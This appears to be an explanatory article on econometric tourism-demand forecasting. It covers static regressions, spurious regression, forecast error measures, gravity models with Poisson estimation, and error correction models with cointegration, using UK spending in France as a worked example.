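# Static and Dynamic Econometric Models for Demand Forecasting: Error Correction, Vector Autoregression and Time-Varying Parameters

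## What does a static demand model estimate, and how are its forecasts judged?

An econometric demand model is an equation, fitted to past data, that relates how much people buy of something to the likely causes, chiefly income and prices. Governments and firms use such models to forecast demand for electricity, food, fuel and travel. The simplest kind, the static regression, relates demand in one period to income, prices and other variables in the same period. It leaves out past demand and keeps its coefficients fixed over the whole sample. Among dynamic models, error correction models let demand adjust slowly towards a long-run level, vector autoregressions let demand, income and prices influence one another over time, and time-varying parameter models let the coefficients change over time.

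Most direct comparisons of these models come from international tourism, partly because an unsold hotel room can't be stored and sold later. A business that forecasts too much demand is left with idle capacity, and one that forecasts too little has to turn customers away. National statistics offices also publish long series on travel between particular countries. Song and Zhang (2025), in *Tourism Demand Modelling and Forecasting*, put the literature at more than 600 studies between 1946 and 2023. Li, Song and Witt (2005), in *Recent Developments in Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, reviewed 84 of them and found that the annual samples covered 25 years on average, compared with 14 in an earlier survey. The longer samples made it possible to estimate models with more coefficients.

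### A demand function for UK spending in France

A demand model might be used to forecast what UK residents will spend on travel to France next year. The market is large. In *Travel trends: 2024*, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) estimated that UK residents spent £78.7 billion abroad in 2024, and that residents of Great Britain made 9.1 million visits to France, more than to any other country except Spain.

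Li, Wong and colleagues (2006), in *Tourism Demand Forecasting*, modelled this spending with annual data from 1972 to 2004. Their demand function for France says that

Q = f(Y, P, S, D)

Here Q is real spending in France per UK resident, calculated as total spending divided by the UK population and adjusted for French inflation and the exchange rate. Y is real household disposable income per head in the UK. P is the relative price of France, calculated as the French consumer price index, adjusted for the exchange rate, divided by the British one. P falls if the pound strengthens or French prices fall. S is the price of substitutes, an average of the relative prices of Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, weighted by how much UK visitors spend in each. D is a dummy variable, equal to one in exceptional years and zero in all others. For France, the exceptional years are those of the oil crisis,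 1974–75.

Li, Wong and colleagues left out some plausible causes of spending. They excluded travel cost because they were explaining spending inside the destination, and excluded the destination's image and the make-up of the travelling public because no long data series existed for them. Only 24 of the 84 studies that Li, Song and Witt reviewed included travel cost, partly because published air fares bear little relation to what people on package tours with charter flights pay.

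Estimation requires a definite shape for the function. The usual choice is multiplicative:

Q = A × Y^β₁ × P^β₂ × S^β₃ × e^(β₄D + ε)

where ε is an error term that collects everything else. Taking natural logarithms of both sides, and writing β₀ for ln A, gives an equation that is linear in the coefficients:

ln Q = β₀ + β₁ ln Y + β₂ ln P + β₃ ln S + β₄D + ε

This is a log-linear static regression, and 53 of the 84 reviewed studies used the log-linear form. Its attraction is that the coefficients are elasticities. A small change in the logarithm of income is the same thing as a proportional change in income, so if prices and the dummy stay put,

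β₁ = (change in ln Q) / (change in ln Y) = (% change in Q) / (% change in Y)

By the same reasoning, β₂ is the own-price elasticity and β₃ is the elasticity with respect to the price of substitutes. In a linear equation, Q = a + bY, the income elasticity would be bY/Q, which changes as people get richer. The log-linear form keeps the elasticity the same at every level of income, in 1972 as in 2004, which is convenient but also a strong assumption about how consumers behave.

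### The estimates, and a forecast by hand

Li, Wong and colleagues obtained these static estimates for France:

ln Q = −0.100 + 2.200 ln Y − 2.258 ln P + 0.850 ln S − 0.232D

When UK income per head rises by 1%, real spending per head in France rises by 2.2%. Economists call a good with an income elasticity above one a luxury, and Li, Song and Witt found elasticities above one in most of the tourism literature. A 1% rise in the relative price of France goes with a fall of about 2.3% in real spending. Spending in pounds falls by only about 1.3%, because each meal and hotel night that people still buy costs more. The positive coefficient on S means that spending in France rises when its four rivals become more expensive. A negative coefficient would have meant that British travellers treat them as complements, places to visit together. The dummy coefficient converts to e^(−0.232) = 0.79, so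 spending in the oil crisis years was about 21% below what incomes and prices alone would imply.

The standard errors are 0.133 for the income elasticity and 0.340 for the own-price elasticity. The usual range of two standard errors either side of the estimate is 1.93 to 2.47 for income and a much wider −2.94 to −1.58 for price.

To turn the equation into a forecast, suppose that next year UK income per head rises by 3%, the relative price of France by 2% and the price of substitutes by 1%, with no crisis. The constant cancels out when the equation for this year is subtracted from the equation for next year, which leaves

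change in ln Q = 2.200 × ln 1.03 − 2.258 × ln 1.02 + 0.850 × ln 1.01
= 0.0650 − 0.0447 + 0.0085 = 0.0288

Since e^0.0288 = 1.029, the forecast is growth of 2.9%. If the equation gives £100 per head for this year, it gives £102.90 for next year. Q excludes changes in French prices and population, so a tour operator who wants total spending in current pounds must include both. If British inflation is 2%, French prices in pounds rise by about 4%. With British population growth of 0.5%, total spending rises by a factor of 1.029 × 1.040 × 1.005, or 7.6%.

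The £100 in this example is the equation's value for the current year, and actual spending may differ from it. If people spent £104, the forecast for next year is still £102.90, a fall of 1% from actual spending, because a static regression does not carry the £4 difference forward.

The price coefficient can also be biased, because a regression of quantity on price estimates demand correctly only if the price changes for reasons unrelated to that demand. If French hotels raise their prices whenever the British arrive in large numbers, high prices will tend to accompany high spending, and travellers will look less sensitive to price than they are. Li, Song and Witt observed that tourism researchers had ignored this problem. In effect, these researchers assumed that destinations can serve any number of visitors at the going price. That may be nearly true for visitors from one origin country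 among many, though in 2005 Li, Song and Witt thought it still needed checking.

The spending figures are survey estimates. The ONS changed the design of its passenger survey in July 2024, and it advises against using editions of its annual series on residents' visits abroad that are older than the 2019 edition. Extending the French example to the present therefore requires joining series produced by different methods, and a change in method can be mistaken for a change in demand.

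### Non-stationary series and spurious regression

The standard errors above are trustworthy only under conditions that economic data often violate. A series is stationary if its mean and variance stay the same over time, so that it keeps coming back to the same level. Incomes, prices and tourist spending seldom do this. The simplest non-stationary series is the random walk,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + aₜ

in which each value equals the previous one plus a fresh random shock, aₜ. The shocks never fade. After t steps the variance is t times that of a single shock, and the series has no level to return to. Its changes, by contrast, are just the shocks and are stationary. Econometricians say that a series whose changes are stationary in this way is integrated of order one. Li, Wong and colleagues ran two standard tests and classed every variable in their equations, dummies aside, as integrated of order one.

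Drifting series can easily appear to be related when they are not. For example, spending per head in France over six years might be £100, £104, £106, £110, £112 and £116, while a tree in a Tokyo park measures 200, 203, 209, 212, 218 and 221 centimetres. A regression of spending on the tree's height gives an R-squared of 0.97, meaning that height "explains" 97% of the variation in spending, and associates each extra centimetre with 69 pence more spending. The fit is close because both series rise over time, but their yearly changes move in opposite directions. Spending grew by £4 in the years when the tree grew by 3 centimetres, and by only £2 in the years when it grew by 6.

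Regressions can show false relationships even between series that have no steady upward trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. A conventional test at the 5% level should wrongly indicate a relationship in about five of the 100 pairs, but it did so in roughly three-quarters of them. The ordinary formula understated the true spread of the estimated slope so much that a researcher would have needed a t-ratio (the coefficient divided by its standard error) of about 11, instead of the customary 2, to treat the relationship as significant. With five unrelated explanatory variables, the test was wrong in 96% of cases, and the average R-squared, corrected for the number of variables, was 0.59. When Granger and Newbold used the changes in the random walks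 instead, the rate of false findings dropped to between 2% and 10%.

They also treated a high R-squared with a low Durbin-Watson statistic as a warning sign. The Durbin-Watson statistic is close to 2 when each regression error is unrelated to the one before and close to 0 when successive errors are nearly alike. One of their examples, from work by D. K. Sheppard, is a regression of UK consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure for 1947 to 1962. In levels, the corrected R-squared was 0.99 and the Durbin-Watson statistic was 0.59. In changes, the corrected R-squared was −0.03, so the apparent fit disappeared. They advised estimating the regression in both levels and changes and comparing the results.

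Collecting more data does not remove the nonsense correlation between unrelated random walks. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, trace the problem to Udny Yule's experiments of 1926 and extend it to distance correlation. This measure also detects curved relationships, and its true value is zero only for independent variables. In their simulations, the average distance correlation between unrelated random walks was 0.51 with 50 observations and 0.50 with 5,000. Between the underlying shocks, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.03 over the same increase in sample size. Each new point on a random walk repeats most of the history in the previous point, so a longer series contains much less new information than its length suggests.

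The French equation does better than the tree. Li, Wong and colleagues found evidence of cointegration, a stable long-run relationship among drifting series, for each of their five destinations, and the static equation for France passes their test for correlated errors. Although its R-squared is 0.979, the equation fails two other tests. Ramsey's test checks whether the equation has the right form, and Chow's test of predictive failure checks whether the errors in later years are too large for coefficients fitted to earlier years.

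### Testing a forecast

A close fit to the past is therefore poor evidence that an equation will forecast well, a point Hyndman and Athanasopoulos make about forecasting in general in the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. Forecasters instead fit the model on an estimation period and compare its forecasts with data held back from a later test period. The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation used to make the forecast and the date being forecast. Li, Wong and colleagues first estimated their models on data from 1972 to 1996 and forecast one to four years ahead. They then extended the estimation period one year at a time until it ended in 2003, forecasting again after each extension. This rolling procedure gave them eight one-year-ahead forecasts for each destination.

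The forecaster running such a test must still choose which values of income and prices to put into the equation. An ex post forecast uses the values that actually occurred in the test period. An ex ante forecast uses only information available when it is made, so income and prices must be forecast too. The textbook's chapter *Forecasting with regression* makes this distinction. The two forecasts can differ widely. In the French example, suppose the forecaster had expected income to grow by 3% and it grew by 1%. The equation would give demand growth of 2.9% with expected income, but a fall of 1.4% with actual income. The econometrician Dave Giles (2013) notes on his blog that predicting the explanatory variables can be a major source of forecasting error. Dropping a variable that matters can even improve the forecast if nobody can predict that variable well.

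Ex post tests therefore show how well an equation captures the link between demand and its causes, but they overstate how well it would forecast in practice. Song and Zhang describe accurate ex post forecasts as a main aim of most studies in the field. Fewer studies tried to produce forecasts that a business could have used at the time.

Every test also needs a benchmark. The usual one is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, for monthly and quarterly data, the value from the same period a year earlier. It is hard to beat when a series is close to a random walk, because the latest value then contains most of what can be known about the next one. Granger and Newbold remarked that no-change forecasts of economic series are often adequate for this reason.

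An invented example shows how the common error measures work. Suppose spending per head was £80, £86, £84, £92 and £96 in the estimation period, and the test period lasts four years. Each forecast is for one year ahead.

| Test year | Actual | Regression forecast | Size of error | % error | Naive forecast | Size of error | % error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £95 | £5 | 5.0 | £96 | £4 | 4.0 |
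| 2 | £110 | £121 | £11 | 10.0 | £100 | £10 | 9.1 |
| 3 | £120 | £114 | £6 | 5.0 | £110 | £10 | 8.3 |
| 4 | £125 | £130 | £5 | 4.0 | £120 | £5 | 4.0 |

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the percentage errors, ignoring their sign. For the regression it is (5 + 10 + 5 + 4)/4 = 6.0%, and for the naive forecast it is 6.4%.

The root mean square percentage error (RMSPE) squares the percentage errors, averages them and takes the square root. For the regression this gives √((25 + 100 + 25 + 16)/4) = 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for the naive forecast. Squaring gives large errors more weight. If the regression had been exactly right in three years and wrong by 24% in the fourth, its MAPE would still be 6%, but its RMSPE would be 12%.

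Percentage errors also have faults. A forecast of £50 when people spend £100 is 50% out, while a forecast of £100 when they spend £50 is 100% out, so the same £50 error counts for more when the forecast is too high. Percentage errors can also become very large when actual spending is close to zero. If spending fell to £2 in one year, a forecast of £10 would be 400% out and would far outweigh the other results. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that the standard measures, including those used in two well-known forecasting competitions, could give infinite or undefined values in common situations.

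They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute error that a one-step naive forecast would have made in the estimation period. In the example, spending in the estimation period changed by £6, £2, £8 and £4, an average of £5. The regression's errors average £6.75, so its MASE is 6.75/5 = 1.35. The naive forecast does worse over the test years, with a MASE of 7.25/5 = 1.45. Both values can exceed one because the divisor comes from the estimation period, when spending varied less.

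These figures alone don't show whether one model's lead over another is more than luck. The standard check, due to Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, tests whether the average difference between the two models' losses in each period is distinguishable from zero. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, favours the MASE partly because it has the statistical properties this test requires, which various other measures lack. The test also needs a reasonable number of forecasts. Li, Wong and colleagues had eight or fewer per destination at each horizon and did not run it, on the grounds that such tests tend to be biased in small samples. Over four test years, a lead of 6.0% to 6.4% could easily be due to chance.

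## What do static regressions and gravity models miss when demand changes over time?

The static equation for France explains one flow of spending over 33 years. A gravity model explains many flows at once, such as the number of visitors from each of 100 countries to each of the others. It relies mainly on the size of the two places and the distance between them, by analogy with Newton's law that attraction rises with mass and falls with distance. *Gravity models for tourism demand modeling* (Rossello and Santana Gallego, 2022) reviews 143 papers and describes the approach as centred on structural rather than dynamic factors.

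### The gravity equation

A simple version for tourism is

Tᵢⱼ = A × Yᵢ^β₁ × Yⱼ^β₂ × Dᵢⱼ^β₃ × e^(β₄Lᵢⱼ + β₅Bᵢⱼ) × ηᵢⱼ

Here T is the number of visitors from country i to country j, Y is each country's GDP and D is the distance between them. L equals one if the two countries share a language and zero otherwise, B does the same for a shared border, and η is an error term that averages one. Taking logarithms gives

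ln Tᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ ln Yᵢ + β₂ ln Yⱼ + β₃ ln Dᵢⱼ + β₄Lᵢⱼ + β₅Bᵢⱼ + ln ηᵢⱼ

so β₁, β₂ and β₃ are elasticities, as in the static regression. To measure the effect of distance, de Graaff, Panzera and de Groot (2025), in *Going the distance?*, collected 870 estimates from 139 tourism studies. With the methods they prefer, the average elasticity is −0.99, so a country twice as far away receives about half as many visitors, other things being equal. Some of this effect comes from features that go with distance. Nearby countries often share a border, for example, and people travel more readily to a neighbour they know. After allowing for such features, de Graaff and colleagues put the elasticity at −0.83, which means that doubling the distance reduces the flow by 44%.

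Critics long objected that the equation fitted the data well but had no basis in theory. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, derived a version for trade from consumers who buy goods from every region and treat them as imperfect substitutes:

xᵢⱼ = (yᵢyⱼ / W) × (tᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))^(1−σ)

In this equation, x is exports from i to j, yᵢ and yⱼ are the incomes of the two regions, and W is world income. The trade cost t multiplies the price, so a value of 1.2 adds 20% to it. The elasticity of substitution σ, which is greater than one, measures how readily consumers switch between goods from different regions. Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the two regions' "multilateral resistance", each an average of the barriers between that region and all its trading partners. Trade therefore depends on the barrier between two regions relative to their barriers with everyone else. By the same logic, New Zealanders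 visit Australia in large numbers partly because other large destinations are much further away.

Leaving out multilateral resistance can badly distort a gravity model's results. In 1995 John McCallum found that, after controlling for size and distance, Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with US states. When Anderson and van Wincoop ran his regression on 1993 data, they got a factor of 16.4. The equivalent regression for trade among US states gave a factor of only 1.5, although the border was the same. Canada is a small economy that trades heavily with the United States, so the border greatly raises the provinces' average trade barrier and pushes them to trade with one another. After including multilateral resistance, Anderson and van Wincoop found that the border reduced trade between the two countries by 44%.

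For tourism, Morley, Rossello and Santana-Gallego (2014), in *Gravity models for tourism demand*, based the equation on the choices of individual travellers. De Graaff and colleagues offer a derivation in which each person takes at most one trip a year. The share of travellers from i who choose j is

πᵢⱼ = (Bⱼ / (τᵢⱼpⱼ))^θ / Σₛ (Bₛ / (τᵢₛpₛ))^θ

where B now stands for a destination's attractiveness, p for its price level and τ for the cost of getting there. The sum covers all destinations, including the home country. The exponent θ is larger when travellers have similar tastes and when they devote more of their income to travel. Income itself cancels out of the fraction because it raises the value of every destination in the same proportion. Multiplying the share by the number of travellers gives the flow. The theory thus divides a given number of travellers among destinations, but it does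 not explain why the number of travellers grows.

### Least squares, Poisson estimation and fixed effects

The traditional way to estimate the equation is ordinary least squares on the logarithms. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006), in *The log of gravity*, showed that this can give biased elasticities when some kinds of flow vary more around their average than others. Suppose countries 1,000 km away each send 100,000 visitors. Of the countries 2,000 km away, half send 25,000 and half send 75,000, an average of 50,000. Doubling the distance halves the average flow, so the elasticity is −1. But the log regression averages the logarithms of 25,000 and 75,000, which gives the logarithm of about 43,300, so it estimates an elasticity of −1.21. It also leaves out any pair of countries with no visitors, because zero has no logarithm.

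Their remedy is Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML). This method keeps the flow itself on the left-hand side and chooses the coefficients so that

Σ (Tᵢⱼ − T̂ᵢⱼ) × zᵢⱼ = 0

for the constant and for every explanatory variable z, where T̂ is the flow that the equation gives. In the example, the fitted equation passes through the average flows of 100,000 and 50,000, and the elasticity is −1. The name refers to the Poisson distribution for counts, but the data need not follow that distribution. The method requires only that the equation for the average flow is correct. Looking back in *The Log of Gravity at 15* (2021), Santos Silva and Tenreyro concluded that in most cases there is no reason to consider another estimator for gravity equations. Tourism researchers have been slower than trade economists to adopt it. Least squares produced 64% of the estimates that de Graaff and colleagues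 collected, and PPML 23%.

About half of those estimates come from models with fixed effects, which are separate constants for each origin, destination or pair. Origin and destination effects absorb multilateral resistance and any other lasting trait of a country, such as its climate. Pair effects absorb the pair's lasting traits, including distance, language and borders, so a model that includes them cannot estimate a distance elasticity. With data for several periods, researchers can also give each origin and destination a separate constant for each period. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina (2024), in *Gravity Predictions of International Migration Flows*, found that a model with all these constants fitted migration among 200 countries best. They point out that it cannot produce forecasts because the constants for future periods are unknown.

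### Differences between pairs and changes within a pair

Distance and language help to explain why Britain receives more visitors from Ireland than from Chile. They explain none of the growth in visits from Ireland, because they don't change. When a forecaster subtracts the gravity equation for one year from the equation for the next, they drop out:

change in ln Tᵢⱼ = β₁ × change in ln Yᵢ + β₂ × change in ln Yⱼ + change in ln ηᵢⱼ

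Any forecast of growth must come from the two GDP coefficients. Without fixed effects, these coefficients mostly reflect differences between countries, which are much larger than changes over time. A rich country may send ten times as many tourists abroad as a poor one because it has more airports, longer paid holidays and more people with relatives overseas. When a country's income rises by 10%, it does not gain all of these within a year.

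The usual measures of fit barely reveal the problem. Suppose three pairs of countries have flows of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million visitors, which change by +10%, −10% and +20% the next year. An equation that gives each pair its own constant, and predicts no change for any of them, has an R-squared of 0.999 in logarithms. Similarly, Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina's model with pair effects and the two countries' populations had a pseudo R-squared, a comparable measure of fit for PPML, of 0.954. Adding the countries' age structure and incomes and the number of earlier migrants raised it only to 0.955.

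Pair effects also lowered the estimated link between earlier and new migration. In a model with distance, language, borders, colonial ties and separate constants for origins and destinations, a 1% larger stock of earlier migrants was associated with 0.48% more migration. With pair effects instead, the figure was 0.14%. The higher estimate seems to include the effect of lasting ties between countries, so a forecaster who used it would predict too much new migration whenever the migrant stock grew.

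De Graaff and colleagues found that the distance elasticity remained stable over 25 years, even as flights became cheaper. Cheaper travel could still have increased flows, because if travel costs fall by the same percentage on every route, all flows grow and the distance elasticity stays the same. The growth then appears in the constant A, which a static model keeps fixed.

The basic gravity model can also fail to explain differences between places. In *Reevaluating tourism econometrics*, Padrón-Ávila (2025) found that neither economic size nor distance significantly predicted arrivals on 33 small islands, although a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Padrón-Ávila adds that gravity models were not designed to predict tourist arrivals.

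### Slow adjustment, feedback and changing elasticities

A static regression for one pair of countries uses only data from that pair, so it does not confuse differences between places with changes over time. It still assumes that demand responds within the period, does not affect income or prices, and has constant elasticities.

Demand often responds late. People book holidays months ahead, return to places they know and take time to hear about price changes. They may also wait to see whether a pay rise lasts. Li, Song and Witt found that income was less significant in equations for short-run changes than in long-run equations. They linked this to Milton Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, which holds that people base their spending on the income they expect over a long period.

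Suppose that a 10% rise in income eventually raises demand by 20%, and that demand closes half of the remaining gap each year. Demand is then up by 10% after one year, 15% after two and 17.5% after three. A static equation with the long-run elasticity of 2 forecasts the full 20% in the first year, which is too high. With an elasticity of 1, the forecast would be right in the first year and too low afterwards. Error correction models can forecast the gradual rise because they estimate both the long-run effect and the speed of adjustment.

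Demand can also affect the variables that the equation takes as given. When busy French hotels raise their prices, they can make a forecast wrong as well as bias the price coefficient. At the estimated elasticity of −2.258, a 3% rise in relative prices after a crowded season would cut real spending by about 6.5%, and a forecaster who assumed unchanged prices would miss the fall. In a gravity model, visitors' spending adds to the destination's GDP, which is one of the explanatory variables. A vector autoregression can include this feedback because it has a separate equation for each variable.

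Feedback is sometimes too small to matter. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina assume in their projections that migration has no effect on living standards, because most estimates of its labour market effects are close to zero. In tourism, assuming no feedback is safer for a large country with many kinds of visitor than for a small island that depends on its hotels for income.

The elasticities themselves may change over time. When few people travel abroad, rising incomes turn many of them into first-time tourists. Later, most people who want a foreign holiday already take one, so rising incomes add fewer new tourists. Suppose that the income elasticity falls steadily from 2.4 to 1.4 over the sample, while income grows at a constant rate. A regression with fixed coefficients gives the average elasticity, 1.9. If income then grows by 10%, the regression predicts that demand will grow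 by 19.9%, with compounding, but it grows by only 14.3%.

The forecast of the level of demand has an even larger error. Demand grew quickly in the early years and more slowly later, so a straight line through the logarithms ends up above actual demand. If actual demand in the last year of the sample is 100, the equation gives about 109. Its forecast for the next year is 130, which is 14% above the actual figure of 114. A time-varying parameter model could lower its estimate of the elasticity as new data arrived, although it would take some time to reach 1.4.

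### The latest forecast error

The forecaster in this example could have seen that the equation was already 9% too high. A static regression does not use such errors to adjust later forecasts, so they can recur from one year to the next. Suppose UK residents spent £100 a head in France last year, perhaps because a new low-cost airline route raised spending, and the equation gave £85, which is 15% too low. If the equation predicts growth of 3%, its forecast for this year is £87.55. If the route is still running and spending also grows by 3%, it reaches £103, and the forecast is again 15% too low.

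How much of the error to carry forward depends on how long errors tend to last. Let uₜ be the error in logarithms, and suppose that

uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where ρ is the share of an error that survives from one year to the next and eₜ is a new shock. Last year's error was ln(100/85) = 0.163. If ρ is 0.8, the expected error this year is 0.130, and the corrected forecast is 87.55 × e^0.130 = £99.70. If ρ is zero, the original forecast needs no correction. The Durbin-Watson statistic is roughly 2(1 − ρ), so a value of 0.4 would suggest a ρ of about 0.8. The actual equation for France passed its test for correlated errors, so there may be less to gain from correcting it. The correction also fades as the horizon lengthens. With ρ at 0.8, only 41% of an error is left after four years.

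Econometricians can make this correction and still keep the static equation. The Cochrane–Orcutt procedure estimates ρ together with the elasticities, and several of the static studies that Li, Song and Witt reviewed used it. With income as the only explanatory variable, substituting the error process into the static equation gives

ln Qₜ = (1 − ρ)β₀ + ρ ln Qₜ₋₁ + β₁ ln Yₜ − ρβ₁ ln Yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

This correction is a special case of the autoregressive distributed lag model (ADLM), a regression of demand on its own past values and on current and past explanatory variables. The general model allows any coefficient on last year's income, but the correction requires it to equal −ρβ₁, which means that demand responds fully to income within the year and only the unexplained part persists. If people take several years to respond to a pay rise, the correction may still improve the forecast, but the forecaster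 will mistake a slow response for a persistent error.

### Dynamic gravity models and the case for static ones

Researchers can make a gravity model dynamic by adding last year's flow to the explanatory variables. If the coefficient on that flow is 0.6 and the first-year income elasticity is 0.8, the long-run income elasticity is 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2. The lagged flow also carries part of last year's error into the forecast. But when a model has pair effects and covers only a few years, least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient on the lagged flow.

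Other versions account for the past less directly. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina's model includes the stock of earlier migrants, which grows as people move, so past flows influence later ones. The gravity model in *Including the gender dimension of migration is essential to avoid systematic bias* (2025) includes a time trend and its square. These terms change every flow by the same percentage, so they can't represent growth on one route and decline on another.

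Researchers can also estimate separate coefficients for each period, but they must then decide which will apply in the future. Qi and Bircan (2023), in *Modelling and predicting forced migration*, instead let the coefficients differ between flows. They compared this model with a fixed-effects gravity model on European data and found that predictive power depended heavily on the circumstances, so the extra flexibility doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

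Out-of-sample tests of gravity models against dynamic models are rare, especially in tourism. None of the 22 tourism forecasting studies that Li, Song and Witt ranked included a gravity model. The closest evidence comes from migration. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina report that their gravity model with pair effects predicted flows for 2015–2020 about as well as other researchers' Bayesian models, one of which treats the decision to leave a country separately from the choice of destination. They disagree with critics who have argued that gravity models cannot predict changes over time. However, a single five-year period is weak evidence, because a model can do well on it mainly by getting the large, stable flows right.

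Gravity models can also forecast demand for a pair of countries with no past data, based on similar pairs. They can estimate the effect of a shared language or border, which is impossible with data on a single pair because neither ever changes. Morley and colleagues attribute the model's return to tourism research to its use in evaluating structural factors like these.

A static regression has the advantage of few coefficients. The equation for France has five, while a vector autoregression with four variables and two lags has nine in each equation and 36 in total. With 25 years of annual data, only 23 observations would be left for estimating each equation of the vector autoregression. A simple equation with known faults can forecast better than a more realistic one whose coefficients are imprecisely estimated. In a study of tourism to Denmark included in Li, Song and Witt's ranking, the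 static regression came first overall, ahead of the time-varying parameter model, the vector autoregression and the error correction models.

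## How does an error correction model forecast demand that adjusts slowly?

An error correction model (ECM) forecasts the change in demand from the changes in income and prices and from the gap between last period's demand and its long-run level. It is a rearrangement of the autoregressive distributed lag model (ADLM).

### From the ADLM to the error correction form

Write q for ln Q and y for ln Y. With income as the only explanatory variable, an ADLM with one lag is

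qₜ = a + φqₜ₋₁ + b₀yₜ + b₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Subtracting last period's demand from both sides turns the left-hand side into a change, Δqₜ = qₜ − qₜ₋₁:

Δqₜ = a − (1 − φ)qₜ₋₁ + b₀yₜ + b₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

This period's income is last period's income plus the change, so yₜ₋₁ + Δyₜ can replace yₜ:

Δqₜ = a + b₀Δyₜ − (1 − φ)qₜ₋₁ + (b₀ + b₁)yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Collecting the constant and last period's levels in a bracket gives the error correction form:

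Δqₜ = b₀Δyₜ − λ(qₜ₋₁ − c − kyₜ₋₁) + εₜ

where λ = 1 − φ, c = a/(1 − φ) and k = (b₀ + b₁)/(1 − φ).

The short-run elasticity is b₀, the response of demand to income within the period. The long-run elasticity is k, because once income and demand have both stopped changing, the bracket must be zero and q = c + ky. The bracket is therefore the gap between last period's demand and its long-run level, and λ, the speed of adjustment, is the share of that gap that closes each period.

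With φ = 0.5, b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0, half of the gap closes each year and the long-run elasticity is 1/0.5 = 2, as in the earlier example of a delayed response to a 10% rise in income. If income keeps growing, demand settles below its long-run level by (k − b₀)/λ times the growth rate, which is 4% here when income grows by 2% a year.

The Cochrane–Orcutt correction is the special case in which k equals b₀, so the short-run and long-run elasticities are the same.

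Researchers seldom know in advance how many lags matter, so many use general-to-specific selection, an approach associated with the econometrician David Hendry. Song, Smeral and colleagues (2008), in *Tourism Forecasting*, applied it to quarterly visitor spending in 25 countries and country groups. They started with four lags of every variable, deleted the least significant term, re-estimated the equation and repeated this until every remaining explanatory variable was significant at the 5% level. The final equation also had to pass tests for correlated errors, unequal error variance, wrong functional form, non-normal errors and predictive failure. With three explanatory variables, this search starts from 20 coefficients, before any seasonal dummies. Because it tests so many terms on the same data, some of those it keeps will look more significant than they are.

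For annual spending in France, Li, Wong and colleagues found that one lag was enough. Their reduced ADLM is

ln Qₜ = −0.064 + 0.425 ln Qₜ₋₁ + 1.042 ln Yₜ − 1.150 ln Pₜ − 0.656 ln Pₜ₋₁ + 0.838 ln Sₜ₋₁ − 0.151Dₜ

The selection removed last year's income and this year's price of substitutes. The speed of adjustment is 1 − 0.425 = 0.575, and the long-run income elasticity is 1.042/0.575 = 1.81. The long-run elasticity for the relative price of France is (−1.150 − 0.656)/0.575 = −3.14.

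### Cointegration

The same algebra works for any ADLM, even one fitted to two unrelated series, but the bracket describes a genuine long-run relationship only if the series are cointegrated. *Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) defines series that are each integrated of order one as cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary. Here that combination is q − ky, which keeps returning to the same average even though demand and income may each drift without limit.

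Engle and Granger proved that cointegrated series always have an error correction form, and that series integrated of order one are cointegrated if an ECM relates them. This is because a gap between the series can close only if at least one of them responds to it. A single demand equation assumes that demand is the variable that adjusts. This was roughly true in their quarterly data on US consumption and income from 1947 to 1981, where spending on non-durable goods closed about 14% of the gap each quarter and income did not respond significantly. Economists might also expect wages and prices to move together, but the tests found no evidence of cointegration between them in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s.

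The test that Engle and Granger recommend uses the errors u from a static regression. It fits

Δuₜ = −θuₜ₋₁ + lagged changes in u + a new error

If θ is zero, the errors are non-stationary and the variables are not cointegrated. Because least squares minimizes the size of u, the errors tend to look stationary even when the series are unrelated. To allow for this, the test requires a t-ratio of about 3.2 with two variables and 100 observations.

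The cointegration test can still miss a real relationship. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, where 80% of a gap remained after each period, the test detected cointegration in only 31% of samples. In another set, with longer lags, it did so in 90%. The annual samples in the tourism studies that Li, Song and Witt reviewed were much shorter on average, so failing to detect cointegration in such a sample is weak evidence against it.

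### Why the same data give different elasticities

The Engle–Granger method estimates the model in two steps. The forecaster first runs the static regression, whose coefficients become the long-run elasticities, and then regresses the change in demand on the changes in the explanatory variables and on last period's error from the static regression. The static regression performs badly when the series are unrelated, but it is useful when they are cointegrated. Any wrong value of k leaves some of the drift in income in the errors, which then grow very large as the sample lengthens, so least squares converges on the right value unusually fast. For the same reason, the bias that arises when busy hotels raise their prices disappears in a long enough sample. Engle and Granger warn against using the Cochrane–Orcutt correction in the first step, because the estimates may then fail to approach the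 true values.

In a short sample, slow adjustment can bias the first step. Suppose the true model is again φ = 0.5, b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0, with a long-run elasticity of 2 and no random errors. Income is flat for two years, then rises by 10% in the third year and again in the fifth. In logarithms multiplied by 100, income is 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 and 20, and demand is 0, 0, 10, 15, 27.5 and 33.75. A static regression on these six years gives an elasticity of 1.53, because demand has not caught up with income. If the pattern continues for 40 years, the estimate reaches 1.98. An ADLM gives exactly 2 from the first six years, because it allows for the delay.

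Simulations also support including lags when estimating long-run relationships. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, found that leaving out lags can substantially bias the long-run estimates in small samples. Inder (1993), in *Estimating long-run relationships in economics*, found that estimates that include the lags are much more reliable, even when the equation contains more lags than it needs.

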